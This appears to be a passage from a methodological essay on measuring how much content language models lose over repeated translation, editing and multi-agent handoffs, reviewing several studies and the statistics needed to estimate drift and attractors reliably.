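> The trial enrolled 240 adults with epilepsy and lasted six months. The drug reduced seizures by 15 percent. It is safe for all patients with healthy kidneys.

A careless rewrite changes one number and drops one qualification:

> The trial enrolled 240 adults with epilepsy and lasted six months. The drug reduced seizures by 50 percent. It is safe for all patients.

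A careful rewrite changes most of the words and keeps the meaning:

> Researchers studied 240 adults with epilepsy for six months and found that the medicine lowered seizure frequency by 15 percent. Any patient with normal kidney function can take it safely.

| Measure | Careless rewrite | Careful rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the source (0 to 1) | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Words inserted, deleted or replaced | 4 | at least 21 |
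| Facts in the rewrite that the source supports | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Facts in the source that the rewrite supports | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Questions with the same answer as in the source | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Word overlap here is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts, a form of the ROUGE-1 score. Related scores count shared runs of words (BLEU) or characters (chrF). Overlap and edit distance both rank the dangerous rewrite far above the accurate one. These measures are useful mainly when the wording should stay the same, as in a quotation or a contract.

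Embedding similarity is less affected by synonyms, so the careful rewrite would no longer look like a different text. But the careless rewrite would also score very high, because it is about the same trial and uses almost the same words.

Entailment tests are more sensitive to errors like these. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and a model trained on pairs of texts can estimate the probability of entailment, contradiction or neither. The test should run in both directions, because the rewrite has lost information if only the source entails the rewrite, and added information if only the rewrite entails the source. Dropping a qualification often counts as adding information because it makes the claim stronger. For example, "safe for all patients" implies "safe for all patients with healthy kidneys", but not the reverse. The changed number is a contradiction.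 A test on the whole passage would probably report only the contradiction and miss the dropped qualification, which is a reason to test sentence by sentence.

Counting facts means splitting a text into short statements and checking each one. The source has five: the 240 adults, their epilepsy, the six months, the 15 percent, and the drug's safety with healthy kidneys. The result again depends on which text is checked against the other. The source supports three of the careless rewrite's five facts, but the rewrite supports four of the source's five, because a drug that is safe for everyone is safe for people with healthy kidneys. A rewrite consisting of one true sentence would score 100 percent on the share of its own facts that the source supports, whatever it left out. Measuring the share of source facts that survive would reveal those omissions, but inventions don't lower that share.

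Another method is to write questions about the source and have a model answer them from the rewrite alone. The result depends on the questions. "Which patients can take the drug safely?" exposes the dropped qualification, but the answer to "Is it safe for patients with healthy kidneys?" is yes with either text. Questions about the source also miss most facts that the rewrite added.

A judge model reads both texts and gives a score. It could catch both errors, but a single number doesn't show which fact changed, and the score depends on the judge and its scoring rules. Structured parsing replaces the judge with a program that turns each text into named fields, such as "participants: 240" and "effect: 15 percent", and compares them. It ignores harmless rewording and detects any change in a field, but somebody has to write a parser for each kind of document, and ordinary prose is hard to parse.

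### Repeated translation

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, tracked several of these measures over long chains. They took 150 texts of 100 to 200 words from each of three collections: book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B translated each text from English into another language and back 100 times. Each round trip takes two model calls, so each chain has 200 steps.

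The measures were BLEU, ROUGE-1, chrF, two other similarity scores and FActScore, which is the share of a text's facts that a reference supports. The reference was the source text, so omissions alone don't lower FActScore. Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the facts. For the news articles, the average FActScore gradient was as follows:

| Intermediate language | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| French | −0.004 | −0.007 |
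| German | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Dutch | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Vietnamese | −0.008 | −0.027 |
| Chinese | −0.011 | −0.024 |
| Thai | −0.018 | −0.038 |

These gradients can be used to rank the languages, but they cannot be average losses per round trip over the whole chain, because a gradient of −0.038 per trip would lower the score by 3.8 over 100 trips and the score can fall by at most 1.

Mohamed and colleagues expected more content to survive in languages that resemble English, including in script. But with Mistral, Vietnamese did slightly worse than Chinese, although it uses the Latin alphabet. This better fits their other explanation, that models lose more in languages that are less common in their training data.

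Llama repeatedly translated one news item into Thai and back. In the original, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After ten round trips, the story was that a bus had received a $50,000 fine. After 100, it was that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock, followed by an explosion. A check for the figure 50,000 would have passed all three versions, even though the currency had changed and the figure had gone from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation.

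More complicated chains lost content very quickly. When each round trip passed through both French and Thai, with one of the two models chosen at random for each translation, only 6.3% of the facts in the output were supported by the source after ten trips. When Chinese and German were added, the figure was 5.4%. Both kinds of chain ended at 4%. Mohamed and colleagues conclude that adding languages speeds up the loss, but ten trips take 50 model calls with four languages and only 30 with two. Both scores are too close to zero to show which chain loses more per call.

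Two smaller experiments on Llama, with 30 news articles each, tested ways to reduce the loss. The first varied the temperature, with French as the intermediate language. At a temperature near zero, the fact score dropped slightly over the first two round trips and then stayed level. At a temperature of 1, it kept falling. The near-zero result is evidence that loss need not accumulate, although the paper describes degradation as inevitable and some loss may be. The second experiment varied the prompt. A long prompt that forbade adding, omitting or modifying any detail preserved more content than the standard prompt, which asked for all the original meaning. A bare request to translate preserved the least.

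The researchers also ran chains of rephrasing, again on 30 articles. Word overlap fell quickly, while the fact score declined more steadily and had not clearly levelled off after 100 steps. Overlap alone would have suggested a faster loss of content than the fact score did.

### Edits with an exact inverse

If a text is translated into another language and back, a perfect translator would return the original meaning, so the result can be checked against the source. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) extended this idea to office work. In its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, a model might be asked to split a charity's accounting ledger into separate files by expense category and then, in a new session, to merge those files in date order. Any difference between the result and the original ledger is an error.

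The benchmark has 310 sets of documents and tasks from 52 fields, including crystallography, recipes, subtitles and music notation. Each set has five to ten such pairs of edits. The documents are 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long, and the model also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related material that it doesn't need. The main experiment ran 19 models through ten round trips, or 20 interactions, each of which is one step of the chain.

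To compare a document with its original, Laban and colleagues wrote a parser and a scoring rule for each field. For a recipe, ingredients and cooking steps each make up 40% of the score, and tips 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score sharply, but rewriting 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms doesn't affect it.

They then checked whether generic measures could have replaced the parsers, using 9,851 documents from the experiment. GPT 5.4 as a judge came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.63 with the parser-based score. But any measure can easily detect severe truncation, so the researchers repeated the comparison on only the documents within 20% of the original length. There the judge's correlation was 0.47. Squaring it gives 0.22, which is the basis for their finding that generic measures explain at most 25% of the variance, though the same calculation gives 40% for the full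 sample. Word overlap and edit distance had correlations of about 0.40 on the length-matched documents. BERTScore, which compares embeddings of individual tokens, had only 0.28, probably because it read just the first 512 tokens.

As in the drug example, overlap measures gave low scores to documents that had changed only in wording, while embeddings and judge models gave high scores to documents with serious errors. But these comparisons treat the parsers' scores as correct, so flaws in the parsers would also lower the correlations.

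All 19 models lost content. The table gives the scores of six of them, out of 100.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

These scores date from April 2026 and do not show how the newest models perform. Models had been improving quickly on the benchmark. The versions of GPT 4o and GPT 5.4 in the table are only 16 months apart.

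Extrapolating from short chains can be inaccurate. After one round trip, GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 have almost the same score, at 91.5 and 91.1. If every later trip preserved the same share as the first, their scores after ten trips would be about 41 (0.915¹⁰) and 39 (0.911¹⁰). GPT 5 actually ends at 48.3 and Kimi at 64.1, so the forecasts are too low by 7 and 25 points and rank the two models in the wrong order. After the first trip, GPT 5 lost an average of about 7% of its remaining score per trip, and Kimi about 4%.

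Scores were lower on longer documents. GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on those of about 10,000. Removing the unneeded material raised its score from 71.5 to 77.8, while giving it tools for editing files and running code lowered it to 68.3. Scores also varied by field. In Python code, 17 of the 19 models preserved essentially everything, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the researchers' threshold of 98 in only 11 of the 52 fields.

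Four OpenAI models kept losing content up to 100 interactions, though more slowly. GPT 5.4's score fell from 72.9 after 20 interactions to 58.7 after 100, in runs that reused the same five to ten edits. In a separate test on 50 fields, GPT 5.4 scored 66.9 after 20 interactions when the edits varied and 87.1 when one edit and its inverse alternated. In the alternating runs, it made most of its errors early and then changed the document little. Most experiments on transmission chains repeat one instruction, so they may understate the loss in systems where each agent has a different job.

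A round trip measures two steps together, so it can't show which one caused an error. A model that does only part of the first edit also has less to undo, which can make its score look better. A judge model found partial edits in 16.7% of the steps it examined. The method requires an edit with an exact inverse, which rules out summarising and most changes of style.

### Gradual loss and sudden failure

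The average scores decline smoothly, but most individual documents' scores do not. Laban and colleagues call a fall of at least 10 points in one round trip a critical failure. These failures account for 81% of GPT 5.4's total loss and an even larger share of the other models' losses. By the twentieth interaction, 55% of GPT 5.4's runs had included at least one critical failure, compared with 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

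An average doesn't show whether every document loses content gradually or some lose a lot at once. Suppose that each round trip removes 2% of what remains of every document. After ten trips, every document retains about 82% of its content. Now suppose instead that each trip has a 5% chance of destroying 40% of what remains of a document and otherwise does no harm. The average after each trip is the same as in the first case, but after ten trips about 60% of the documents are intact and the rest have lost at least 40% of their content.

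A rate of loss fitted to the average therefore forecasts the average of many documents reasonably well, but any single document poorly. It helps to report, alongside the mean, the share of chains with a large drop and the typical size of that drop. Some drops may come from the measurement, since one misplaced bracket can make an otherwise intact file unreadable to a parser.

The kind of damage matters as well. If a document keeps a share k of its original number of elements, such as ingredients or ledger entries, Laban and colleagues attribute 1 − k of the loss to deletion and the rest to corruption. A recipe that keeps nine of its ten ingredients and scores 0.6 has lost 0.1 to deletion and 0.3 to corruption. By this count, deletion explains 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for the two Claude models. Missing content makes a document shorter, so a simple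 length check can often detect it, whereas corrupted content requires a comparison with the source. (An element that disappears while an invented one takes its place counts as corruption under this rule.)

### Claims passed between agents

Three studies from 2026 apply such measures to short pipelines of agents. In the most detailed, *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) took claims that Wikipedia evidence neither supports nor contradicts and passed each one through five agents. Every agent had to write a concise verified summary for the next agent. Some pipelines used one small open model in all five positions, and another used five different models in a fixed order.

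Cao and Dou first tested whether each output contradicted the original claim. If it didn't, they tested entailment in both directions. They labelled the output "equivalent" if each entailed the other, "expanded" if only the output entailed the claim, "contracted" if only the claim entailed the output, and "lost" if neither did. They also measured added detail as the share of an output's factual statements that neither the original claim nor the available evidence supports.

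| | Same model, stage 1 | Same model, stage 5 | Mixed models, stage 1 | Mixed models, stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 74.7% | 62.7% | 93.5% | 31.3% |
| Expanded | 10.0% | 14.7% | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| Contracted | 3.0% | 3.9% | 0.7% | 6.7% |
| Contradicted | 10.0% | 11.4% | 1.9% | 20.7% |
| Lost | 2.3% | 7.4% | 0.3% | 12.3% |
| Added detail | 0.207 | 0.311 | 0.060 | 0.590 |

With a single model, most of the changes occurred at the first stage, which altered a quarter of the claims. The next four stages added only 12 percentage points. In the mixed pipeline, the largest change came at the fourth stage, which used Mistral 7B. The share of equivalent claims fell from 79.3% to 41.6%, and added detail rose from 0.148 to 0.466. The order of the models never varied, so this change could be due to Mistral, its position or the texts it received.

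Added detail is the share of an output's statements that the claim doesn't imply, so it can rise even when no agent adds anything. An output with one implied statement and one that isn't implied scores 0.5. If the next agent drops the implied statement, the score rises to 1. A cautious remark such as "no evidence confirms this" would also count as added detail, because the claim doesn't imply it.

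Cao and Dou then had the agents pass on a structured record with separate fields for the claim, its support status, its source, the evidence and its history. At the fifth stage of the mixed pipeline, 95.7% of the claims were still equivalent and added detail was only 0.029. This is a large improvement, but it may have come from the agents copying the claim from one field to another rather than from awareness of its status. The average embedding distance from the original was 0.000 over the first three stages of the mixed pipeline, which suggests copying. A control with a claim field and no information about support would separate the two explanations.

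*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model instead in its advertising test. One agent interpreted a technical product report, another wrote an advertisement from that interpretation, and a third polished the advertisement. Only the first agent saw the report. GPT-5 then compared the final advertisement with the report and scored it from 1 (full factual agreement) to 10. Scores of 4 to 6 mean the advertisement omits important constraints, as when a product that is waterproof only in pools becomes "beach-ready". Scores of 7 and 8 mean severe inaccuracies, and 9 and 10 mean fabrication.

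Average scores for five products, with three runs each, ranged from 5.67 to 7.33. The 61 errors included 32 omissions, 24 exaggerations, 3 misrepresentations and 2 fabrications. These counts are more informative than the scores, because the scale mixes the type of error with its severity, so one small invention can be rated worse than several dangerous omissions. The test also lacks a comparison with a single agent that writes the advertisement directly from the report. Advertisements normally exaggerate and leave things out, so without that comparison one can't tell how much of the loss comes from the three handoffs.

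In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) instead measured how well answers agreed with reference facts about ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. The agents answered a prompt in turn, each seeing the prompt and all earlier answers. In chains of three agents, the average hallucination score, which measures unsupported claims, fell from 0.422 to 0.272. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

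The hallucination score and the amount of correct information can both fall, because deleting a doubtful claim lowers the first and deleting a true claim lowers the second. When the researchers matched claims between consecutive answers, they classified 35.2% as corrected, 11.4% as deleted and 7.3% as amplified errors. Another 3.8% were correct claims that the next agent distorted or needlessly removed.

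The fall in hallucination may be largely due to the choice of models. Jamshidi and colleagues' averages for each model match their averages for each position, which implies that GPT-5.3 always came first in the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama-3-70B third. When they varied the order, chains that ended with Llama had final scores of 0.263 and 0.271, while those that ended with GPT-5.3 had scores of 0.326 and 0.338. The study is also limited as a measure of divergence from the source, because an agent that corrects an error in the source text improves agreement with the reference facts but moves the text away from its source.

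### Why lost content does not establish an attractor

The fact scores all fell to about 4% in the translation chains that passed through several languages. These scores, like embedding distances from the source, can level off together while the texts remain completely different from one another, so they are not evidence of an attractor.

The source can still influence what a text is about when the score is low. After 100 round trips, the lorry story had lost almost all of its original facts, but it was still about a road accident and mentioned a large piece of stone and the figure 50,000.

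A useful check is to score each final text against the other sources as well as its own. If a text has 4% support from its own source and 1% from unrelated ones, some of the source's particular content has survived. If both figures are 4%, the support is no more than chance agreement or a lenient checker would produce, so no measurable facts from the source remain.

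## How many texts, steps and repeats does a measurement need?

The number of source texts usually limits a measurement more than the number of chains does, because repeats from the same source text tend to end up alike. Suppose an experiment runs M repeats from each of K source texts, and let ρ be the correlation between the final scores of two repeats from the same text. For estimating the average final score, the K·M chains are worth only

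effective number of chains = K·M / [1 + (M−1)·ρ]

independent ones. With 20 texts, five repeats and a correlation of 0.6, that is 100/3.4, or about 29. A standard error (the typical size of an estimate's sampling error) that treats the 100 chains as independent is therefore too small by a factor of √3.4, or about 1.8. Extra repeats hardly help, since the effective number can never exceed K/ρ, which is 33 here. One chain from each of 100 texts costs the same number of model calls and gives an effective number of 100.

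The formula also applies to a fitted slope, if ρ is the correlation between the repeats' distances from the line. Perez and colleagues fitted each line to 100 pooled points from 20 texts. Pooling doesn't bias the line, but a standard error based on 100 points would be too small. Their check with 100 source texts adds more information than the same number of extra repeats would have.

One remedy is to resample by source text. From the 20 texts, draw 20 with replacement, keep all the chains of each text drawn, and refit the line. The spread of the estimates over a few thousand such draws measures the uncertainty. The other remedy is a multilevel model,

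x(n) = I + s·x(0) + u + e

where all repeats from a text share the deviation u, and e differs from chain to chain. The model estimates both variances, and ρ is the variance of u divided by the sum of the two.

Neither remedy works well with very few independent units. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* ran each condition with five random seeds and acknowledges that, with so few, its 95% bootstrap intervals would contain the true value only about 81% to 83% of the time. Kong and colleagues grouped their errors by run, which is the right unit, but this method needs many runs and most of their conditions had three. For distances between runs, they grouped by pair of runs. Three runs make three pairs, and any two of those pairs share a run, so the pairs aren't independent.

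The code can also make runs depend on each other. In *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) had a language model repeatedly redraw each token in a ring from its neighbours, in random order. In an early version, all the repeats in a batch shared one random order, which made the error bars about eight times too small and reversed the conclusion. Reusing a random seed across source texts could cause the same problem in a text chain.

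Steps within a chain are not independent observations. If a property follows the linear model with one-step slope r, then n steps of a settled chain estimate the property's long-run average about as precisely as n(1−r)/(1+r) independent texts. For r = 0.75, 50 steps are equivalent to about seven independent texts.

### Noise in the source score

Errors in the source texts' scores make an attractor look stronger than it is. Let the reliability be the share of the variance in the source scores that reflects real differences between the texts. Then

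measured slope = true slope × reliability

With a true slope of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.8, the measured slope is 0.72, so the strength appears to be 0.28 instead of 0.10. Errors in the final scores add scatter around the line but don't bias it.

The cause is regression to the mean. The texts with the highest source scores include a disproportionate number that the scorer rated too high. Their later scores will be lower on average even if rewriting didn't change the property being scored. With no pull and a reliability of 0.8, the fit would still give an attractor of strength 0.2, located at the average source score.

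The estimated position of the attractor is wrong too. Suppose the source texts average 0.2, the true attractor is at 0.8 and the true slope is 0.9, so the true strength is 0.10. The mean then rises by 0.06 in one step. Dividing this rise by the true strength and adding the result to 0.2 gives the correct position of 0.8. Using the overestimated strength of 0.28 instead puts the attractor at 0.41.

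A scorer that always gives the same text the same score can still be noisy in this sense. A sentiment program that adds up word ratings may overrate a complaint because it contains the word "great", and the error disappears when a model rewords the sentence without that word. Scoring several paraphrases that people judge equally positive would reveal this error, as would using a second scorer that works differently, but scoring the same text twice would not.

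Perez and colleagues chose their texts in a way that makes regression to the mean more likely. For toxicity, they picked five comments from a large set, with scores spaced about evenly from the lowest to the highest. Comments chosen for extreme scores tend to have extreme errors. Character counts have no such errors, so the toxicity scorer may account for some of the difference they found in attractor strength between toxicity and length.

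Averaging several scores with independent errors raises reliability. The average of four scores, each with a reliability of 0.8, has a reliability of 0.94, which would bring the measured slope to 0.85. A wider spread of source texts also raises reliability, provided the texts really differ.

If the linear model holds, we can also cancel the error without knowing the reliability, by dividing the fitted slope from the source to step 20 by the fitted slope from the source to step 10. With a true ten-step slope of 0.9, the measured slopes are 0.648 and 0.72, and their ratio is 0.9. This works poorly when the slopes are close to zero, because the ratio is then mostly noise.

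### Short chains with an unknown resting level

A different error affects slopes fitted from step to step within a chain. If the chain's resting level is unknown, the regression has to estimate it from the same few texts. Any short series spends some time above its own average and some time below it, so it appears to keep returning to that average even if nothing pulls it there. The estimated slope is too low by roughly

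(1 + 3r)/T

where T is the number of steps. At r = 0.9 and T = 10 this is 0.37, so a slope of 0.9 would appear as about 0.53, and the one-step strength as 0.47 instead of 0.10.

Statisticians have known about this bias since at least 1954, when Kendall's *Note on Bias in the Estimation of Autocorrelation* and Marriott and Pope's *Bias in the Estimation of Autocorrelations* appeared in the same issue of Biometrika. Le Breton and Pham list both among several works that derived series expansions of the bias.

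The formula is too crude to correct very short chains. *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes* (2020) simulated 10,000 series for each of many slopes, at lengths from 10 to 50, and described a linear correction as too inaccurate for small samples. For example, solving the formula for r at T = 10 turns an estimate of 0.7 into (0.7 + 0.1)/0.7, or 1.14, which would mean that the chain is moving away from its resting level.

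Running more chains removes only part of the bias. Pooling many chains eliminates the 2r/T that arises because the slope is a ratio of two random quantities. The remaining (1+r)/T comes from estimating a separate level for each chain, and it persists however many chains are added because each one brings another unknown level. Nickell (1981) derived expressions for this remainder in *Biases in Dynamic Models with Fixed Effects*. For settled chains with r = 0.9 and ten steps, it is about 0.24, so the estimated slope is about 0.66 even with a hundred thousand chains.

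This matters for the per-step regression with a separate intercept for each source text, which can reveal chains that return to different levels. Suppose all chains share one resting level and a one-step slope of 0.982, so that the slope from source to step 50 is 0.4. With one chain per text, and source scores spread no more widely than the chains' long-run scores, the per-step regression gives a slope of about 0.93, which is 0.02 when raised to the 50th power. Anyone comparing 0.02 with 0.4 would wrongly conclude that the chains return to different levels.

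Running several repeats of each text reduces the bias, because the repeats share an intercept, and five repeats reduce it to less than a fifth. Using source texts that start far from the resting level also reduces it. *Estimating Dynamic Panel Models* (Hausman and Pinkovskiy, 2017) proposes calculating the bias as a function of the slope and solving the resulting equation for the slope. The regression from source to final score avoids the bias, because it has a single intercept and the experimenter fixes the source scores before any step adds noise.

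### The uncertainty of the position

The position is a ratio, so its uncertainty can be large and lopsided when the slope is near 1. Let D be the mean change from source to final score, S the strength, and a and b their standard errors. Fieller's method asks which distances q between the mean source score and the attractor are compatible with the data. It keeps every q for which

(D − q·S)² ≤ 4·(a² + q²·b²)

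where the factor 4 gives roughly 95% confidence. (This form treats D and S as uncorrelated, as they are for a least-squares line with fixed source scores.)

In a hypothetical example, source texts average 0.2, the attractor is at 0.8, and the standard errors are 0.02 for the mean change and 0.05 for the strength.

| Steps | Mean change | Strength | Estimated position | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
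| 10 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.50 to 1.70 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.69 to 0.94 |

The two estimates are nearly identical, but the data after 10 steps are compatible with positions well above 1, the highest possible score. If the standard error of the strength were 0.09, zero strength would be plausible and the interval for the attractor's position would have no upper end, though it would still exclude every position on the scale below 0.44. In such cases it is better to report that the texts are moving up and that the attractor is at 0.44 or higher than to give a single number.

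A bootstrap that resamples source texts gives similar intervals when the strength is clearly above zero. When it isn't, some resamples will have slopes just below 1 and others just above, and the estimated attractor position jumps between huge positive and huge negative values. A percentile interval doesn't show this, so one should also report how many resamples had a slope of 1 or more.

Longer chains can narrow the interval, and so can choosing source texts on both sides of the suspected attractor. If the source texts in the ten-step example averaged 0.8, the mean change would be about zero, and the interval would run only from 0.51 to 1.09.

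Comparisons between positions should account for these differences in precision. To compare models and instructions, Perez and colleagues used a statistical model that weights every estimated position equally, so an imprecise estimate from a weak attractor can influence the result as much as a precise one.

### Many tests

Testing every step for every model, instruction and property produces many false alarms. Perez and colleagues compared 49 later steps with step 1 for 6 models, 3 instructions and 4 properties, which makes 3,528 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about 176 of these would be significant even if nothing really changed after step 1. For a single combination of model, instruction and property, 49 independent tests would give at least one false alarm 92% of the time.

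However, the 49 tests are not independent. Each uses the same texts from step 1, and the texts at step 31 resemble those at step 30. If the scores at step 1 happened to be unusual, the p-values could be low at every later step, so looking at the trend doesn't rule out chance. Most of the p-values fell close to zero, so false alarms probably don't explain the main finding, though they could explain some of the combinations with borderline values.

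The simplest remedy is to name one step in advance, usually the last, and run one test per combination, which leaves 72 tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by 72, giving 0.0007. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the m p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05·k/m, and counts the k smallest as significant. If the tests are independent or positively related, this keeps the expected share of false findings among the significant results to at most 5%.

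A p-value also doesn't measure how much the texts have changed. In a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing two steps, the gap between the cumulative distributions must be about 0.19 to reach the 5% threshold with 100 independent scores per step, but only about 0.019 with 10,000. When the number of chains stays fixed, a falling p-value means a growing gap, but the gap itself, or the change in the mean with an interval, is easier to interpret and compare across studies.

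### A plateau may be a pause

A chain that hasn't changed for a while may change later. In the Mistral-7B chain that turned into hashtags, the jump came at step 14, so an experimenter who stopped at step 13 would have recorded a text of stable length.

When no jumps are observed, the number of steps determines how common jumps could still be. If 100 chains run for 10 steps each and none jumps, the 95% upper limit on the chance of a jump is about 3 divided by the 1,000 observed steps, or 0.3% per step. At that rate, a 500-step chain would have a 78% chance of at least one jump. The calculation assumes that jumps are equally likely at every step, but some may become likely only after the text has changed in a particular way.

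A fitted curve can show that a chain would converge only after the last generation measured. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, each of ten generations is a copy of the same base model, trained on text that the previous generation produced. The study fits an exponential decay with a rate of 0.18 to the changes between generations. On this curve, convergence is only 83% complete at generation 10 and reaches 95% at generation 17. The study nevertheless describes the state at generation 10 as a well-defined attractor.

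Its published scores don't slow down as the curve requires. The share of English verbs with regular forms changed as follows.

| Generations | Total change | Change per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 3 to 5 | 0.06 | 0.030 |
| 5 to 7 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 7 to 10 | 0.07 | 0.023 |

At a decay rate of 0.18, the changes over the last three generations should average about a quarter of the first change, but they are slightly larger than the first change. One measure of the variety of meanings fell faster in the last three generations (0.87 per generation) than in the two before (0.80). Growth in the regular share must eventually slow because the share cannot exceed 1, but these data don't determine the level at which it will stop rising.

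The study also reports that its five seeds ended close together, but all five began from the same data, so they had little distance to close. Its comparison of two different starting collections, one of natural text and one of artificially regular text, is more informative. Over ten generations, the score for systematic sentence structure fell from 0.41 to 0.31 for the natural text and from 0.52 to 0.33 for the regular text. The gap shrank from 0.11 to 0.02, a strength of about 0.8. Both scores were still falling, though, so they had nearly converged but had not yet stabilized.

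### Comparing chains from scattered starts

Statisticians face the same problem in Markov chain Monte Carlo, where they run an artificial random chain until its values follow a distribution they want to study. Their most common check is R-hat, which compares chains from different starting points. Its basic form is

R-hat = √(1 + B/W)

where B is the variance of the chains' averages and W is the average variance within a chain. If the chains have forgotten where they started and have run for long enough, B is small compared with W and R-hat is close to 1.

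Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, recommend at least four chains from widely scattered starts, an R-hat threshold of 1.01 and an effective sample size above 400. At that R-hat, the standard deviation of the chains' averages is about 14% of the standard deviation within a chain. They also treat the two halves of each chain as separate chains, because chains that drift upward together would otherwise have equal averages and pass.

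The older threshold of 1.1 proved too lenient. Chains can move close together and then spread out again, so R-hat can dip below 1.1 long before they have converged. In simulations with four chains of 1,000 values, the traditional version also missed a chain that had the right average but only a third of the others' variance. Vehtari and colleagues fix this by replacing values with their ranks and repeating the check on the distances from the median. Moins, Arbel and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of a local $\hat{R}$ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic*, compute R-hat separately at different quantiles, which catches some further failures. They still call the diagnosis of convergence "an essentially unsolved problem".

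Ordinary R-hat works poorly for text chains because they are short. Even after the source's influence has gone, R-hat cannot be expected to fall below √(1 + 1/E), where E is the number of independent texts equivalent to one chain. Fifty settled steps with r = 0.75 are equivalent to about seven independent texts, so R-hat would be about 1.07 and the chains would fail the test. Reaching 1.01 would take about 350 settled steps per chain.

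Margossian, Hoffman and colleagues (2021), in *Nested $\widehat{R}$*, developed a version for many short chains. It groups chains that begin at the same point and differ only in their random draws, exactly as repeats from one source text do. With one score per chain, B becomes the variance of the source texts' averages and W the average variance among repeats from the same text. If the source no longer matters, the expected B/W is 1/M, which is the chance variation in an average of M repeats. The threshold is therefore

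√(1 + 1/M + τ)

where τ is the largest acceptable ratio of the variance due to the source to the variance among repeats.

With five repeats and no source influence, the diagnostic is √1.2, or about 1.10. If the correlation between repeats is 0.6, the source accounts for 1.5 times as much variance as chance does, and the diagnostic rises to √2.7, or 1.64. But small experiments cannot detect a weak influence. With 20 texts, five repeats and no source influence, chance would push the diagnostic above about 1.16 in 5% of experiments. A tolerance of τ = 0.01 corresponds to a threshold of 1.10, which is too low for this design to enforce.

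Margossian and colleagues tested the method with 2,048 chains, mostly as 16 starting points with 128 repeats each. For that total, they recommend between 8 and 256 starting points. Chains from too few starting points can miss an entire region. If a fifth of source texts lead to a second peak, four randomly chosen texts will all miss it 41% of the time, and 16 texts will all miss it 3% of the time.

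The starting points must also be far enough apart. In the linear model, the average distance from the attractor and the spread due to the source shrink by the same factor at every step. If the source texts begin 0.6 below the attractor on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the remaining distance is always twice the remaining spread. Twenty news reports with almost the same sentiment would therefore pass the test at every step, even while their sentiment was still moving toward the attractor.

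### Trying a design on simulated chains

Each formula above deals with one error, but a real experiment has all of them at once. Simulation can show their joint effect before anyone pays for a model call. A short program generates scores from an assumed process, with a chosen slope, resting levels, noise at each step and errors in the source scores. It then analyzes these scores exactly as it will later analyze the real ones. Repeating this a thousand times shows how far the average estimate is from the true value and how often the 95% intervals contain that value.

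The simulated processes should include some without a shared attractor. In one, the first rewrite moves every text 40% of the way to 0.5 and later rewrites change nothing. In another, the texts never change but the source scores contain errors. In a third, the chains move towards two peaks. If the planned analysis yields a single attractor in all three, it needs additional checks.

Vera Zúñiga withdrew four conclusions after testing the estimators on systems with known answers. One of the four had passed a calibration on a ring of 512 cells over 200 rounds, but the measurement itself used 96 cells over 40 rounds. Similarly, a calibration on chains of 200 steps would be weak evidence that an estimator works in an experiment with chains of 20.

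Such tests can also find programming errors. A ranking function in the same project broke ties by order of appearance, so it returned a correlation of 0.83 for a quantity whose 24 measured values were all exactly zero. In another case, the standard error for a comparison of four independent averages was about half what it should have been, because the code took the mean of their standard errors instead of the square root of the sum of their squares. This briefly produced a positive finding. Vera Zúñiga discovered the mistake while designing a follow-up experiment, after several safeguards had missed it.

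### Dividing 5,000 model calls

Suppose the budget is 5,000 calls, the number Perez and colleagues used for each combination of model and instruction. The source scores average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the one-step slope is 0.982. Each text has its own resting level, unrelated to its source score. These levels average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2. There is enough noise that, at step 50, the distances of two repeats from the line have a correlation of 0.6. The formulas give the following results.

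| Texts | Repeats | Steps | True strength | Standard error of strength | Standard error of position | Position if source scores have reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 5 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 1 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 1 | 100 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| 500 | 1 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

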